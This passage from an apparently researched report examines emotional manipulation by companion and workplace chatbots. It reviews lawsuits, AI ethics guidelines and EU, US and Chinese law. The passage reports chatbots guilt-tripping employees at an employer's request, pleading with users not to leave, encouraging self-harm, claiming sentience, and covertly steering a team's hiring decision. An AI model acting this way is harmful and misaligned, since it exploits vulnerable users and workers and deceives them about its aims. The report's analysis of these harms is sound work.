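The cases are no better than user screenshots for judging how often such things happen, because lawyers choose the worst passages from the worst conversations. Five suits against a product with 20 million monthly users could mean that serious harm is rare or that few families ever read the chats. A company's own documents could help show both how often such things happen and whether the company intended them. But the passages that Horwitz reports from Kentucky's unredacted complaint are conversations and a customer's complaint, not instructions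 to make users dependent.

### No known case about a workplace chatbot

All of these cases concern consumers, and several concern children. No employee, union or regulator is publicly known to have accused an employer of using a team chatbot to manipulate staff.

This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Setzer's mother and Peralta's parents could see what the characters had written. Ana could read the messages that made her feel guilty, but the instruction behind them would be on her employer's system, and she would have to suspect it existed before she could ask a court to order its release. She might have lost only a few evenings to overtime, and few lawyers would take such a small case. She would also be accusing her own employer. Many US employment contracts require private arbitration, so even a successful claim might never become public.

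## Which principles in AI ethics guidelines the misuse violates

Courts have ruled on very little of this misuse, and on no known workplace case. AI ethics guidelines provide another standard for judging it. Governments, companies and campaign groups have published several hundred of these documents since the early 2010s, and nearly all are voluntary. Many seem to have been written for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, so it takes some interpretation to apply their principles to a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty.

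### What researchers found when they compared guidelines

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents. They identified 47 separate principles and grouped them into eight themes:

- privacy: people have a say over data about them and what others do with it;
- accountability: someone answers for a system's effects and puts harm right;
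- safety and security: the system works as intended and resists attackers;
- transparency and explainability: people can find out where a system is in use and how it reaches its results;
- fairness and non-discrimination: the system doesn't treat groups unjustly, and its benefits are open to everyone;
- human control of technology: important decisions remain subject to human review;
- professional responsibility: builders work carefully, consult those affected and plan for long-term effects;
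- promotion of human values: the system serves ends that people value and adds to their well-being.

None of the 47 principles is specifically about manipulation, emotions or vulnerable people. The closest are a principle that people should know when they are dealing with an AI and a very general one about human values and flourishing. The two themes that seem most relevant to manipulation, human control and human values, were also the least common. Each appeared in only 69% of the documents, while fairness appeared in all of them.

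*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents. Five principles each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, and privacy. Freedom and autonomy, which manipulation most directly violates, appeared in only 34. These counts are a poor guide to how much a principle matters, because they reflect what guideline writers thought to mention, which may depend on recent scandals.

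Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, began with the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They found that these covered most of the principles in six earlier documents, and added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand a system and that someone is accountable for it. According to Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, this scheme covers 47 principles, a different set from Fjeld's 47.

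The medical scheme suits manipulation better than Fjeld's themes because it makes autonomy a separate principle. A surgeon who frightens a patient into an operation violates the patient's autonomy even if the operation succeeds. Shevlin applies the five principles to companion chatbots in *All too human* and thinks that following them strictly could prevent most of the harms he describes. For example, non-maleficence would require firm barriers against chatbots encouraging suicide.

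A larger comparison suggests that agreement on principles is shallower than the counts imply. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) used software to analyse the vocabulary of 436 documents, selected from 730. The documents fell into three broad types, which dealt with technical matters, regulation, or innovation and business. Gornet and colleagues point out that a word such as "privacy" or "fairness" may mean different things in the EU and China. They also note that earlier comparisons disagree about whether transparency or privacy is the most common principle.

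Schiff and colleagues compared organisations by scoring 112 documents on 25 topics. Companies tended to emphasise problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as biased algorithms, while campaign groups and governments covered more topics and paid more attention to law. The companies' emphasis may partly explain why manipulation gets so little attention. A company can correct a biased classifier without changing how it makes money, but a companion app that profits from lonely people's reluctance to leave would lose revenue by fixing that problem. However, the documents date from 2016 to mid-2019, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

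### What the EU's expert group wrote about manipulation

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in June 2018, drafted the guidelines in nine months (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

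Unlike Fjeld's themes, the group's principle of autonomy explicitly mentions manipulation. Under this principle, AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", and people must keep full and effective self-determination. Under prevention of harm, the group calls for particular attention to vulnerable people and to imbalances of power, including those between employers and employees. It also asks developers whether their system encourages people to become attached to it, and whether the system makes clear that its social behaviour is simulated.

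These passages cover much of the misuse and fit a workplace chatbot well. But the group didn't define manipulation, and its guidelines provide no test for what counts as "unjustifiably", so an employer could argue that an urgent deadline justifies some pressure.

### IEEE's work on emotional systems

The IEEE committee on affective computing addressed nudging, deception and intimacy directly in a draft chapter, which includes a notice that it doesn't represent IEEE's position.

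The committee recommends that users give explicit consent before being nudged. It also says they should be able to tell a nudge towards healthy eating from one that exploits an imbalance of power, for instance to sell something. It recommends additional safeguards for children and others whom consent can't adequately protect. These recommendations would clearly rule out an employer's secret guilt messages.

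The committee is more permissive about deception. It considers deception generally acceptable if it benefits the person deceived, as it might in a rescue or in the care of old people. The designer must give a reason, an outside authority must approve it, and the user must agree to the circumstances in which the system may deceive. Deception can be transparent to the user in this sense because people can agree to it in general without knowing when it will happen, as they do at a magic show. Deciding what benefits the user is harder, because a companion app's maker could claim that almost anything that keeps a lonely person talking is for their own good.

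On intimacy, the committee recommends that designers avoid isolating users from other people and publicly acknowledge that their systems can cause trouble between partners. It also says systems should not manipulate users psychologically unless the users know about it and have opted in. That exception is reasonable for someone who asks for a jealous character, but it doesn't cover a company that uses the character's jealousy to sell a subscription, because the user agreed only to a story. The committee wrote before today's language models existed, and much of this part of the chapter concerns sex robots.

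IEEE has since turned to formal standards on "emulated empathy". The chair of one IEEE working group describes this as an AI appearing to understand people's feelings and perspectives, and reacting appropriately. IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* on 28 June 2024, and it remains active.

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) followed the 2024 standard on 12 June 2026. It applies to general-purpose AI marketed as a partner, including companions, co-pilots and assistants. The Emotional AI Lab reports that around 70 people developed it over 18 months and that its 29 recommendations cover a product's whole life. Companies don't have to follow either document unless a law or contract requires it. Because the new document's scope depends partly on marketing, the maker of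 a team chatbot might argue that it doesn't apply to a product sold as plain office software. The 2024 standard would be harder to avoid, since it covers any autonomous or intelligent system that attempts to emulate empathy.

IEEE's contributors haven't adopted a simple ban on deception either. *Is deception in emulated empathy innately bad*, an IEEE white paper connected with the new document, notes that people tend to instinctively reject the idea of deceptive AI partners, then reviews a wider range of positions.

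### The five forms of misuse and the eight themes

The table applies Fjeld's themes to the five forms of misuse. Each filled cell gives the reason for a main breach, and an empty cell means the breach is minor or depends on the case.

| Theme | Prolonging use | Inducing a purchase, disclosure or belief | Exposing emotional data or using it against someone | Steering a group | Posing as a being that feels |
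|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | | Sympathy draws out secrets | Feelings reach people the user never meant to tell | | |
| Accountability | | | The person can't contest a false reading | Nobody can tell who influenced the decision | |
| Safety and security | | | Thieves or colleagues can get at the records | | |
| Transparency and explainability | | The chatbot hides whose interests it serves | | Members don't know what the chatbot is trying to achieve | Users get a false idea of what they are talking to |
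| Fairness and non-discrimination | | Lonely and anxious people lose most | Misreadings vary by race and gender | | |
| Human control of technology | The app resists a user's decision to leave | | | People approve a decision the chatbot has shaped | |
| Professional responsibility | Builders reward long sessions without checking their effects | | | | Builders add a pretence that the benefits don't seem to need |
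| Promotion of human values | Users lose time they wanted for other things | The chatbot turns trust into profit | | The group loses its chance to reason together | Users put love and care into a relationship that can't return them |

Safety and security has the fewest entries because a system counts as safe here if it works as intended. A chatbot that makes employees feel guilty because their employer wants it to is working as intended, so it could pass a safety review and still breach several other principles. A chatbot that encourages a user to starve herself, however, is presumably not working as anyone intended.

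Privacy rules can miss manipulation too, since a chatbot doesn't need to store anything to exploit the feelings in someone's latest message.

Promotion of human values covers the most forms of misuse, but it's also the vaguest theme, and a company can usually find some human value that its product promotes. Benke's safeguards, an explanation button and an off switch, rely on transparency and control instead, as do several of the 14 workplace guidelines that Hofeditz and colleagues derived from interviews. Transparency and control are more concrete, but they protect people from manipulation less than they seem to.

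### Why transparency isn't enough

A company can disclose that its chatbot is a machine, whether it reads emotions, and what it's meant to get people to do. Of these disclosures, the one that appears among Fjeld's 47 principles is notice that one is dealing with an AI, which most users of companion apps already know. Shevlin suggests regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human or conscious, which might help users treat the relationship as a kind of game. These reminders wouldn't help with another danger he describes, that someone will ask a chatbot friend what to buy without knowing that commercial motives influence the answer.

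The IEEE committee's request for openness about who is meant to benefit comes closer to the problem. But even complete disclosure wouldn't make every tactic harmless, because guilt and dependence can influence people who see exactly what is happening. A landlord who openly tells a tenant that he is raising the rent because she has nowhere else to go is still exploiting her. A companion app that displayed the message "We ask you to stay because lonely users often do" would be exploiting its users in much the same way.

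Disclosure also leaves users to protect themselves, often when they are least able to. In the DISARM experiment, labels that revealed the chatbot's tactics and possible aims greatly reduced its influence, but some participants apparently still planned to follow its advice. The participants were calm volunteers with nothing at stake. Someone who has just lost a parent, or an employee whose boss installed the chatbot, seems unlikely to be as cautious.

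Transparency may do more good by informing people other than the employees who use the chatbot. Few employers would want a journalist or a union to read an instruction to make staff feel guilty, so having to publish the chatbot's instructions could stop some employers from writing one, even if no employee ever read the published text. This requirement would do little to stop a chatbot from learning the same tactic by trial and error, because there would be no such instruction to publish.

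### Unequal vulnerability

Manipulation can be unfair even if the chatbot treats everyone alike, although discussions of fairness in AI usually concern systems that treat one group worse than another. Suppose a companion app sends 1,000 users the same tearful request to upgrade, and 100 of them are very lonely. If 20% of the lonely users and 2% of the others buy a subscription they will regret, 20 lonely users and 18 others lose money, so more than half of the victims come from a tenth of the users.

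A standard fairness audit would probably miss this. It might compare men with women or one ethnic group with another and find no difference. Loneliness isn't a category that discrimination law usually protects, and it can change from month to month.

Emotion recognition makes the unfairness worse because it lets the app choose its targets. In the example, the company could send the request only to users who sound lonely and spare the other 900. Its complaint rate would fall, and everyone still paying would be someone it had picked out for a weakness. This targeting is a much stronger reason to call the practice unfair than the unequal results alone, since many ordinary things, such as the price of heating, also hurt some people more than others.

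Calling this unfair as well as harmful matters because the two principles lead to different remedies. If only the total harm mattered, the company could defend itself by showing that the average user was better off. That defence fails under a principle of fairness, because the satisfaction of 900 users doesn't compensate the 100 whom the company exploited. The EU expert group also connected the two ideas when it included in its principle of fairness that AI should never lead to people being deceived.

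At work, people are vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with their personality. Someone on a temporary visa or in the last month of probation can't easily refuse overtime, however confident she is. A chatbot with access to her personnel file could exploit that without reading her emotions.

### Whose control?

Fjeld and colleagues describe human control mostly as people being able to review important decisions. This principle, like the workplace guideline on leaving the final decision to a human, gives little protection against a chatbot that manipulates the person who decides.

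*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophy papers about AI agents, quotes one that separates technical autonomy from decisional autonomy, because a system may operate without supervision and still only advise. By this standard, a team chatbot that writes private messages all day but cannot decide anything leaves people in charge. But in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the facilitator had no vote, yet it changed which candidate many groups chose.

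The EU expert group's principle of autonomy fits this problem better. It requires "meaningful opportunity for human choice", and a person's choice is not very meaningful if a chatbot has first made her feel guilty about the alternative. Someone still has to judge how much influence is too much, since colleagues and advertisements also affect what people choose. Klenk asks whether the influencer cared about giving the person a reason, which is probably a better guide than the strength of the influence.

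The principle of human control also doesn't specify which human should be in control. When Ana's employer orders the guilt messages, the harm comes from the human who controls the chatbot. More human oversight would make things worse for her if it only gave her employer finer control. She needs the chatbot to be controlled by someone who doesn't gain from her overtime, such as a works council or an outside inspector.

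### When principles conflict

The best-known conflict is between preventing harm and protecting privacy. To notice that a user is suicidal, a company has to analyse what the user writes, and it may have to tell someone else to get them help. Suppose a companion app has a million users, 500 of them in serious danger. A detector that catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 450 correct alerts and 9,995 false ones. Staff who read every flagged conversation would see the private thoughts of more than 20 people who were not in danger for each person who was.

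The company can reduce the conflict by separating detection from disclosure. After an alert, the chatbot could give the user a helpline number without showing the conversation to anyone, and staff could step in only when the evidence was very strong. Some of the conflict would remain, because a helpline number may not be enough, and the parents of a child who has mentioned suicide dozens of times would want to know.

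The IEEE chapter contains the same conflict. The committee wants nudging systems to keep logs, including users' responses where feasible, and to detect whether a user is a child. But it also wants organisations to limit how much data they hold about individuals and how long they keep it. If a company deletes its records after a week, an investigator can't use them to find manipulation that builds up over a year. A partial solution would be to keep full logs only for test accounts and volunteers, and to let outside researchers examine those logs.

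Transparency can also conflict with privacy. If a chatbot tells a team why it has just suggested a break, it may reveal that one member is upset. The company can settle this conflict fairly easily by showing everyone the chatbot's general instructions and explaining a particular message only to the person whose feelings prompted it. Privacy is harder to protect when an auditor checks whether the system misreads Black employees' emotions more often than white employees', because the auditor needs to know people's race.

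Shevlin considers conflicts between autonomy and well-being the clearest case. A user may want encouragement for self-destructive behaviour, or a sympathetic listener for extreme political views. Shevlin thinks such cases will depend heavily on context. Respect for autonomy seems a good reason to let an adult keep a possessive chatbot character he finds entertaining, but it is a very weak reason to help someone starve herself, partly because an eating disorder may be producing the wish.

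A measure that prevents harm can also cause it. When Replika removed erotic role play, some users said they had lost their best friend. A company that has let people become attached to a chatbot shouldn't abruptly remove the features responsible, and it may owe users a warning and a gradual change. This is a reason not to create the attachment carelessly.

None of the lists ranks its principles to settle such conflicts. The EU expert group accepted that its principles could conflict and asked practitioners to resolve this through reasoning and evidence, which is sensible but leaves them to decide which principle should prevail. However, not every case involves such a conflict. An employer who secretly makes staff feel guilty isn't balancing autonomy against another principle. Revenue and productivity are legitimate aims, but they aren't among Fjeld's eight themes, and a company that presents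 them as "user well-being" creates a false conflict between ethical principles.

### Are principles too vague to matter?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) criticises AI ethics for borrowing its principles from medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient first. They also have long-established norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and authorities that can stop them from practising. AI developers have little of this. If a developer wanted a companion app to let users leave without pressuring them to stay, and her employer objected because it profits from long sessions, she would have no equivalent of a medical board to support her.

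Vague principles are also easy to agree with. Gornet and colleagues quote a critic who asked, "Who could be against beneficence?" The makers of an app that begs users to stay could say they were practising beneficence by keeping lonely people company. The word alone doesn't prove them wrong, so anyone who disagrees needs a definition of manipulation and evidence about how the begging affects people.

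There is some evidence that reading principles doesn't change behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants who were shown the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics didn't choose significantly differently from those who weren't. The experiment only measured answers to imaginary cases after one brief look at the code, so principles may still help a company that trains its staff in them and checks the results.

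Cheong and colleagues make similar criticisms in more recent work. They report that software developers generally know the principles but have trouble applying them, and that the principles can conflict without any indication of which comes first. They also object that lists of principles neglect whole traditions of moral thought, including utilitarian and duty-based ethics. That objection has some force here, because Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means describes what is wrong with the guilt messages better than any of Fjeld's eight themes.

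Campaigners have mostly complained that the guidelines aren't binding. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supports the values in the EU guidelines but calls them only a first step, although one of the organisation's staff sat on the expert group. AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* rejected the concept of trustworthy AI while the guidelines were still a draft. "Trustworthy" is an awkward goal for emotional chatbots because companies can make a chatbot seem trustworthy far more easily than they can make it deserve trust, and seeming trustworthy is enough to manipulate people.

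Defenders of ethics principles reply that the principles influence binding rules. The EU expert group noted that existing law on data protection and consumer rights already reflected many of its principles, and the preamble to the EU's later AI Act refers to the group's work. Stix (2021), who coordinated the group, concedes that governments often fail to act on ethics principles, but argues that authors can make action more likely by involving the people affected and planning for implementation while they write. Influence on a law is hard to prove, though, since legislators might have banned manipulation without any guidelines.

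There is at least as good a case that ethical principles influence design. Benke's safeguards grew out of concerns about transparency and autonomy, and IEEE's committees have moved from general advice to 29 specific recommendations. Developers can also use principles directly in training. Shevlin describes how Anthropic has trained its Claude models by classifying replies as appropriate or inappropriate according to a written set of principles, then using the results for further training.

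A human profession can't do anything similar to its members. A philosopher quoted by Cheong and colleagues suggests that strict rules against deceiving or manipulating people might work for AI, even though they are impossible to enforce on humans. So far, this has worked only partly. When Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts from delusional conversations, a recent Claude model still claimed or implied sentience in more than a quarter of its replies. This kind of training also depends on the developer, and a deployer can add its own instructions afterwards.

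The critics are right that a principle can't do much until someone turns it into a rule specific enough to test. Cheong and colleagues recommend that developers pair the instructions they write for an AI agent with checks. For a companion app, "respect autonomy" could become the rule that the chatbot accepts a goodbye and doesn't ask the user to stay. A tester could then send it a thousand goodbyes and count the violations, much as De Freitas and colleagues did on a smaller scale. Flourish would probably pass, since it used none of the tactics they looked for.

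Such a rule is harder to write for guilt, because a tester who sees only the message can't tell whether an appeal to Ana's concern for a colleague is fair. The rule would have to cover the employer's instructions and staffing decisions as well as the chatbot's words.

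## What the law forbids

The EU expert group's principles had no legal force, but the EU has since written two of the group's concerns into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the most harmful forms of manipulation and of exploiting vulnerable people. Regulators can fine companies that violate it up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. US states have mostly required companion apps to provide notices and suicide-prevention measures. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with office chatbots in mind, so in some respects Ana has less protection than a teenager using a companion app.

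### The EU's ban on manipulation

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions hold at once:

- a company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or uses one;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have;
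- the result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The first condition covers use as well as sale, so Ana's employer couldn't simply blame the chatbot's maker.

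The Act doesn't define a manipulative technique, but the Commission takes it to mean one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The influence needn't be hidden, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. That is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues'. Although the Act says "purposefully", a chatbot can fall under the ban if it learned to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings, even though nobody wanted it to. The Commission excludes incidental manipulation, provided the company took suitable precautions.

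Regulators normally judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets, a test borrowed from consumer law. If a chatbot tailors its messages to one person, they can judge by the effect on that person instead.

Most everyday emotional manipulation would probably escape the ban because the fourth condition requires serious harm. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it accumulates. Two examples in the Commission's guidelines concern companion apps. An app that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour may be illegal, and the guidelines cite Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika for this example. An app that uses emotional computing to be more appealing and engaging is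 legal if it doesn't otherwise manipulate users in ways likely to cause serious harm. Many real apps fall between these examples.

The guilt messages that Ana's employer ordered probably meet the first three conditions, but a few evenings of overtime are not significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if the messages went to a thousand employees for a year and some became ill. The ban is therefore mainly about outcome harm, although regulators can act before the harm occurs.

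EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if the damage is small. But it doesn't protect Ana from her employer, because she isn't a customer.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, since the people this provision protects may already find such decisions harder.

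The European Commission lists poverty, heavy debt, temporary unemployment and migration status as social or economic situations that the ban in Article 5(1)(b) may cover. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. An app that sends tearful requests to upgrade only to users who sound lonely would therefore fall outside that ban. The general ban on manipulation could still apply, but only if the harm was significant, and an unwanted subscription seldom causes that much harm. A chatbot that exploits an employee's temporary visa is more likely to fall under Article 5(1)(b) than one that exploits her grief.

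Children get the strongest protection. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotional responses in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long a child uses it. The Commission also says that harm acceptable for adults may be significant for children.

### Reading emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if nobody shows any harm. Read literally, it would cover every emotion-aware chatbot in a work team.

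The European Commission reads the workplace ban more narrowly. Elsewhere, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. For consistency, the Commission applies the same limit to the ban, and it gives the analysis of written text as an example of what falls outside.

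A chatbot that infers feelings only from the words in a team chat is therefore legal under this provision. It would be illegal if it also inferred them from typing rhythm, which the Commission treats as biometric. Under the guidelines, employers also may not monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams through voices and images in video calls, even to prevent conflict. Benke's chatbots had much the same purpose. An employer could thus use such a chatbot in Slack but not in video calls, unless perhaps it analysed only a transcript.

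This distinction is hard to justify by the reasons for the ban. Emotion recognition was banned because it is unreliable and intrusive and because workers have little power to object, and all of these reasons apply to typed messages too. A court could reject the Commission's reading, since the ban itself doesn't mention "biometric data". But the Act's own definition supports that reading, and employers will presumably rely on it until a court decides otherwise.

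The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices and help for people with conditions such as autism, but not general stress monitoring or even burnout detection. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to prevent theft. An employer could measure the anxiety of someone who works with dangerous machines, but couldn't use the result to judge their performance. The Act allows tiredness detection because it doesn't classify tiredness as an emotion.

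Some of the practices that US workers described to Roemmich and colleagues would be illegal in the EU. A school couldn't analyse a teacher's face and voice to infer stress. A call centre could track customers' anger but not its employees', unless the tracking was for personal training and the results never reached the people who decide on promotions. The AI Act also lets EU countries pass laws that protect workers better.

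### What applies now and what has been postponed

The AI Act also has milder rules, which require companies to inform people or take precautions. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed when some of these rules apply.

| Duty | Who must fulfil it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | The provider, usually the company that built the system | 2 August 2026 |
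| Tell people that a system is inferring emotions from biometric data | The deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and record-keeping | Both | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk requirements were also due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also adds bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but neither ban concerns emotional manipulation.

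The delay affects software that reads employees' moods from text. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the workplace examples include tools that assess performance or monitor behaviour. A text-based mood tracker used for either purpose could therefore count as high-risk, but its maker and the employer have until December 2027 to comply.

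The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI does apply now, except where this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an internal assistant for trained, aware staff as an example of an obvious case, so Ana may not be entitled even to this notice. Companion apps will probably have to repeat the notice, because their users can become attached or dependent. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks, so XiaoIce's reply of "So what?" to the man who suspected it was an AI would not be enough.

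The guidelines come closest to addressing hidden aims in their discussion of AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Ana would learn that the chatbot works for her employer, which she already knows, but not what her employer told it to do to her.

EU data protection law also covers inferences from text. An employer needs a legal basis for recording that Ana seems anxious, and must tell her why it does so and generally give her a copy of the record if she asks. These rules are probably her best legal protection against secret reports to her manager. They are less useful against the guilt messages, because an instruction about how to treat all employees may not count as data about her.

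### Companion laws in the United States and China

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's operations or productivity. Operators must disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

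When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill also restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting. Legislators removed that provision, which was the one most closely related to emotional manipulation.

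New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, refers more directly to emotion. It defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law has no separate rules for minors. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity.

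Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when the user is a minor. The listed techniques include simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave, discouraging breaks, and asking the user to buy something to maintain the relationship. Users can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

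China has rules that protect adults from emotional manipulation too. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, and forbid providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The draft also required emotional companion services to offer an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

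### Three cases

The table applies these rules to a companion app that uses guilt to stop someone leaving, a manager's dashboard of employees' inferred moods, and a chatbot that secretly steers a team's decision.

| Case | Rules most likely to catch it | How it could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-laden farewell to an adult | China's rules; perhaps EU consumer law | California and New York require notices but don't restrict farewells |
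| Guilt-laden farewell to a child | Washington's law from 2027; the EU's vulnerability ban if serious harm is likely | A single farewell rarely causes serious harm |
| Dashboard based on voices or faces | The EU's workplace ban | The ban doesn't apply outside the EU |
| Dashboard based on typed messages | EU data protection law; probably the high-risk rules from December 2027 | The system uses no biometric data |
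| Secret steering of a team's decision | The EU's manipulation ban if serious harm is likely | Most office decisions don't cause serious harm, and the US companion laws exempt workplace tools |

Consumer law probably protects adults in the EU from manipulative chatbot farewells better than the AI Act does. The Act's ban on manipulation depends on significant harm. Staying on an app for another minute doesn't meet that threshold, though becoming dependent on it after months of such farewells might. Consumer law requires only that a practice is likely to affect a consumer's decision, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. No court is known to have applied this to a chatbot's farewell.

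Washington's list also covers some replies to a user's goodbye more clearly than others. It clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!", but the most effective reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a promise of one more thing to say, expresses no distress. A court could still find that it discourages breaks, but a company could reasonably argue that it was harmless.

The dashboard's legality depends mostly on where its data come from. Suppose one manager receives a weekly list of anxious employees drawn from recorded calls, and another receives a list drawn from Slack messages. The lists could be identical and equally damaging to someone's career, but in the EU the workplace ban would cover only the one drawn from calls. Removing names might not make that list legal, because the ban covers inferring an individual's emotions, regardless of what the manager sees. Both lists would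 be legal under California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots.

The third case depends on what the team is deciding. If a chatbot calms engineers so that they approve a product with a dangerous defect, the EU's manipulation ban could well apply, because harm to other people counts. It probably wouldn't apply if the chatbot steered them towards a different launch date for a harmless product. Saying only true things is not a complete defence, since the European Commission notes that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. A regulator would need to see the chatbot's instructions or many of its conversations to prove the bias.

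If the team is choosing whom to hire, the high-risk rules could also apply from December 2027. DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as covering tools that materially influence access to jobs, even when a human makes the final decision.

### The dispute over disclosure

Critics think lawmakers have focused on the wrong problem. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports that US lawmakers have introduced hundreds of bills on chatbot safety in two years, and that most address disclosure and reminders rather than manipulative design. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says in the same report that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot. Knowing this doesn't stop them from responding emotionally.

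The evidence on companion apps mostly supports Luria. Many people in the farewell experiment were polite to a chatbot they knew was software, and one of Cao and colleagues' interviewees confided in ChatGPT more readily because it was software. A reminder every three hours also comes too late for a fifteen-minute conversation.

Disclosure still has some value. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. It should help where people can't tell they are dealing with an AI, as with a synthetic voice on the telephone or an AI posing as a colleague. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that people resist AI agents more when they know the agents are AI, at least until the agents outnumber them. Notices are cheap to provide, and a regulator can check them in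 minutes. In the United States, notice requirements are also easier to defend in court, because judges generally accept a duty to disclose plain facts more readily than a ban on saying certain things.

The weakness of the EU and US disclosure rules described here is that none requires companies to reveal a chatbot's tactics and aims, the information that protected people in the DISARM experiment. The Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that deceptive techniques can distort people's behaviour despite a notice, in which case the ban on manipulation may apply. A notice is therefore no defence in the EU, but it may satisfy a US state law that requires nothing else.

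### Who writes the definitions

Which products a law covers can matter as much as what it forbids. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

An exemption for general assistants would put some of the most serious known cases outside the law, including the many delusional conversations with ChatGPT that Moore and colleagues studied. New York's law already creates a similar problem by exempting systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could try to qualify for that exemption by changing its advertising, even if people kept using the product for comfort.

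The companies have a reasonable case for narrow definitions. Almost any modern chatbot can hold a friendly conversation, so a broad law could require a coding assistant to display break reminders and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Complying with fifty different state definitions would also be expensive, particularly for small firms. Legislators need technical advice, and the companies that build chatbots know things about them that nobody else does. Helping to draft a law is normal lobbying and doesn't prove that the law is bad.

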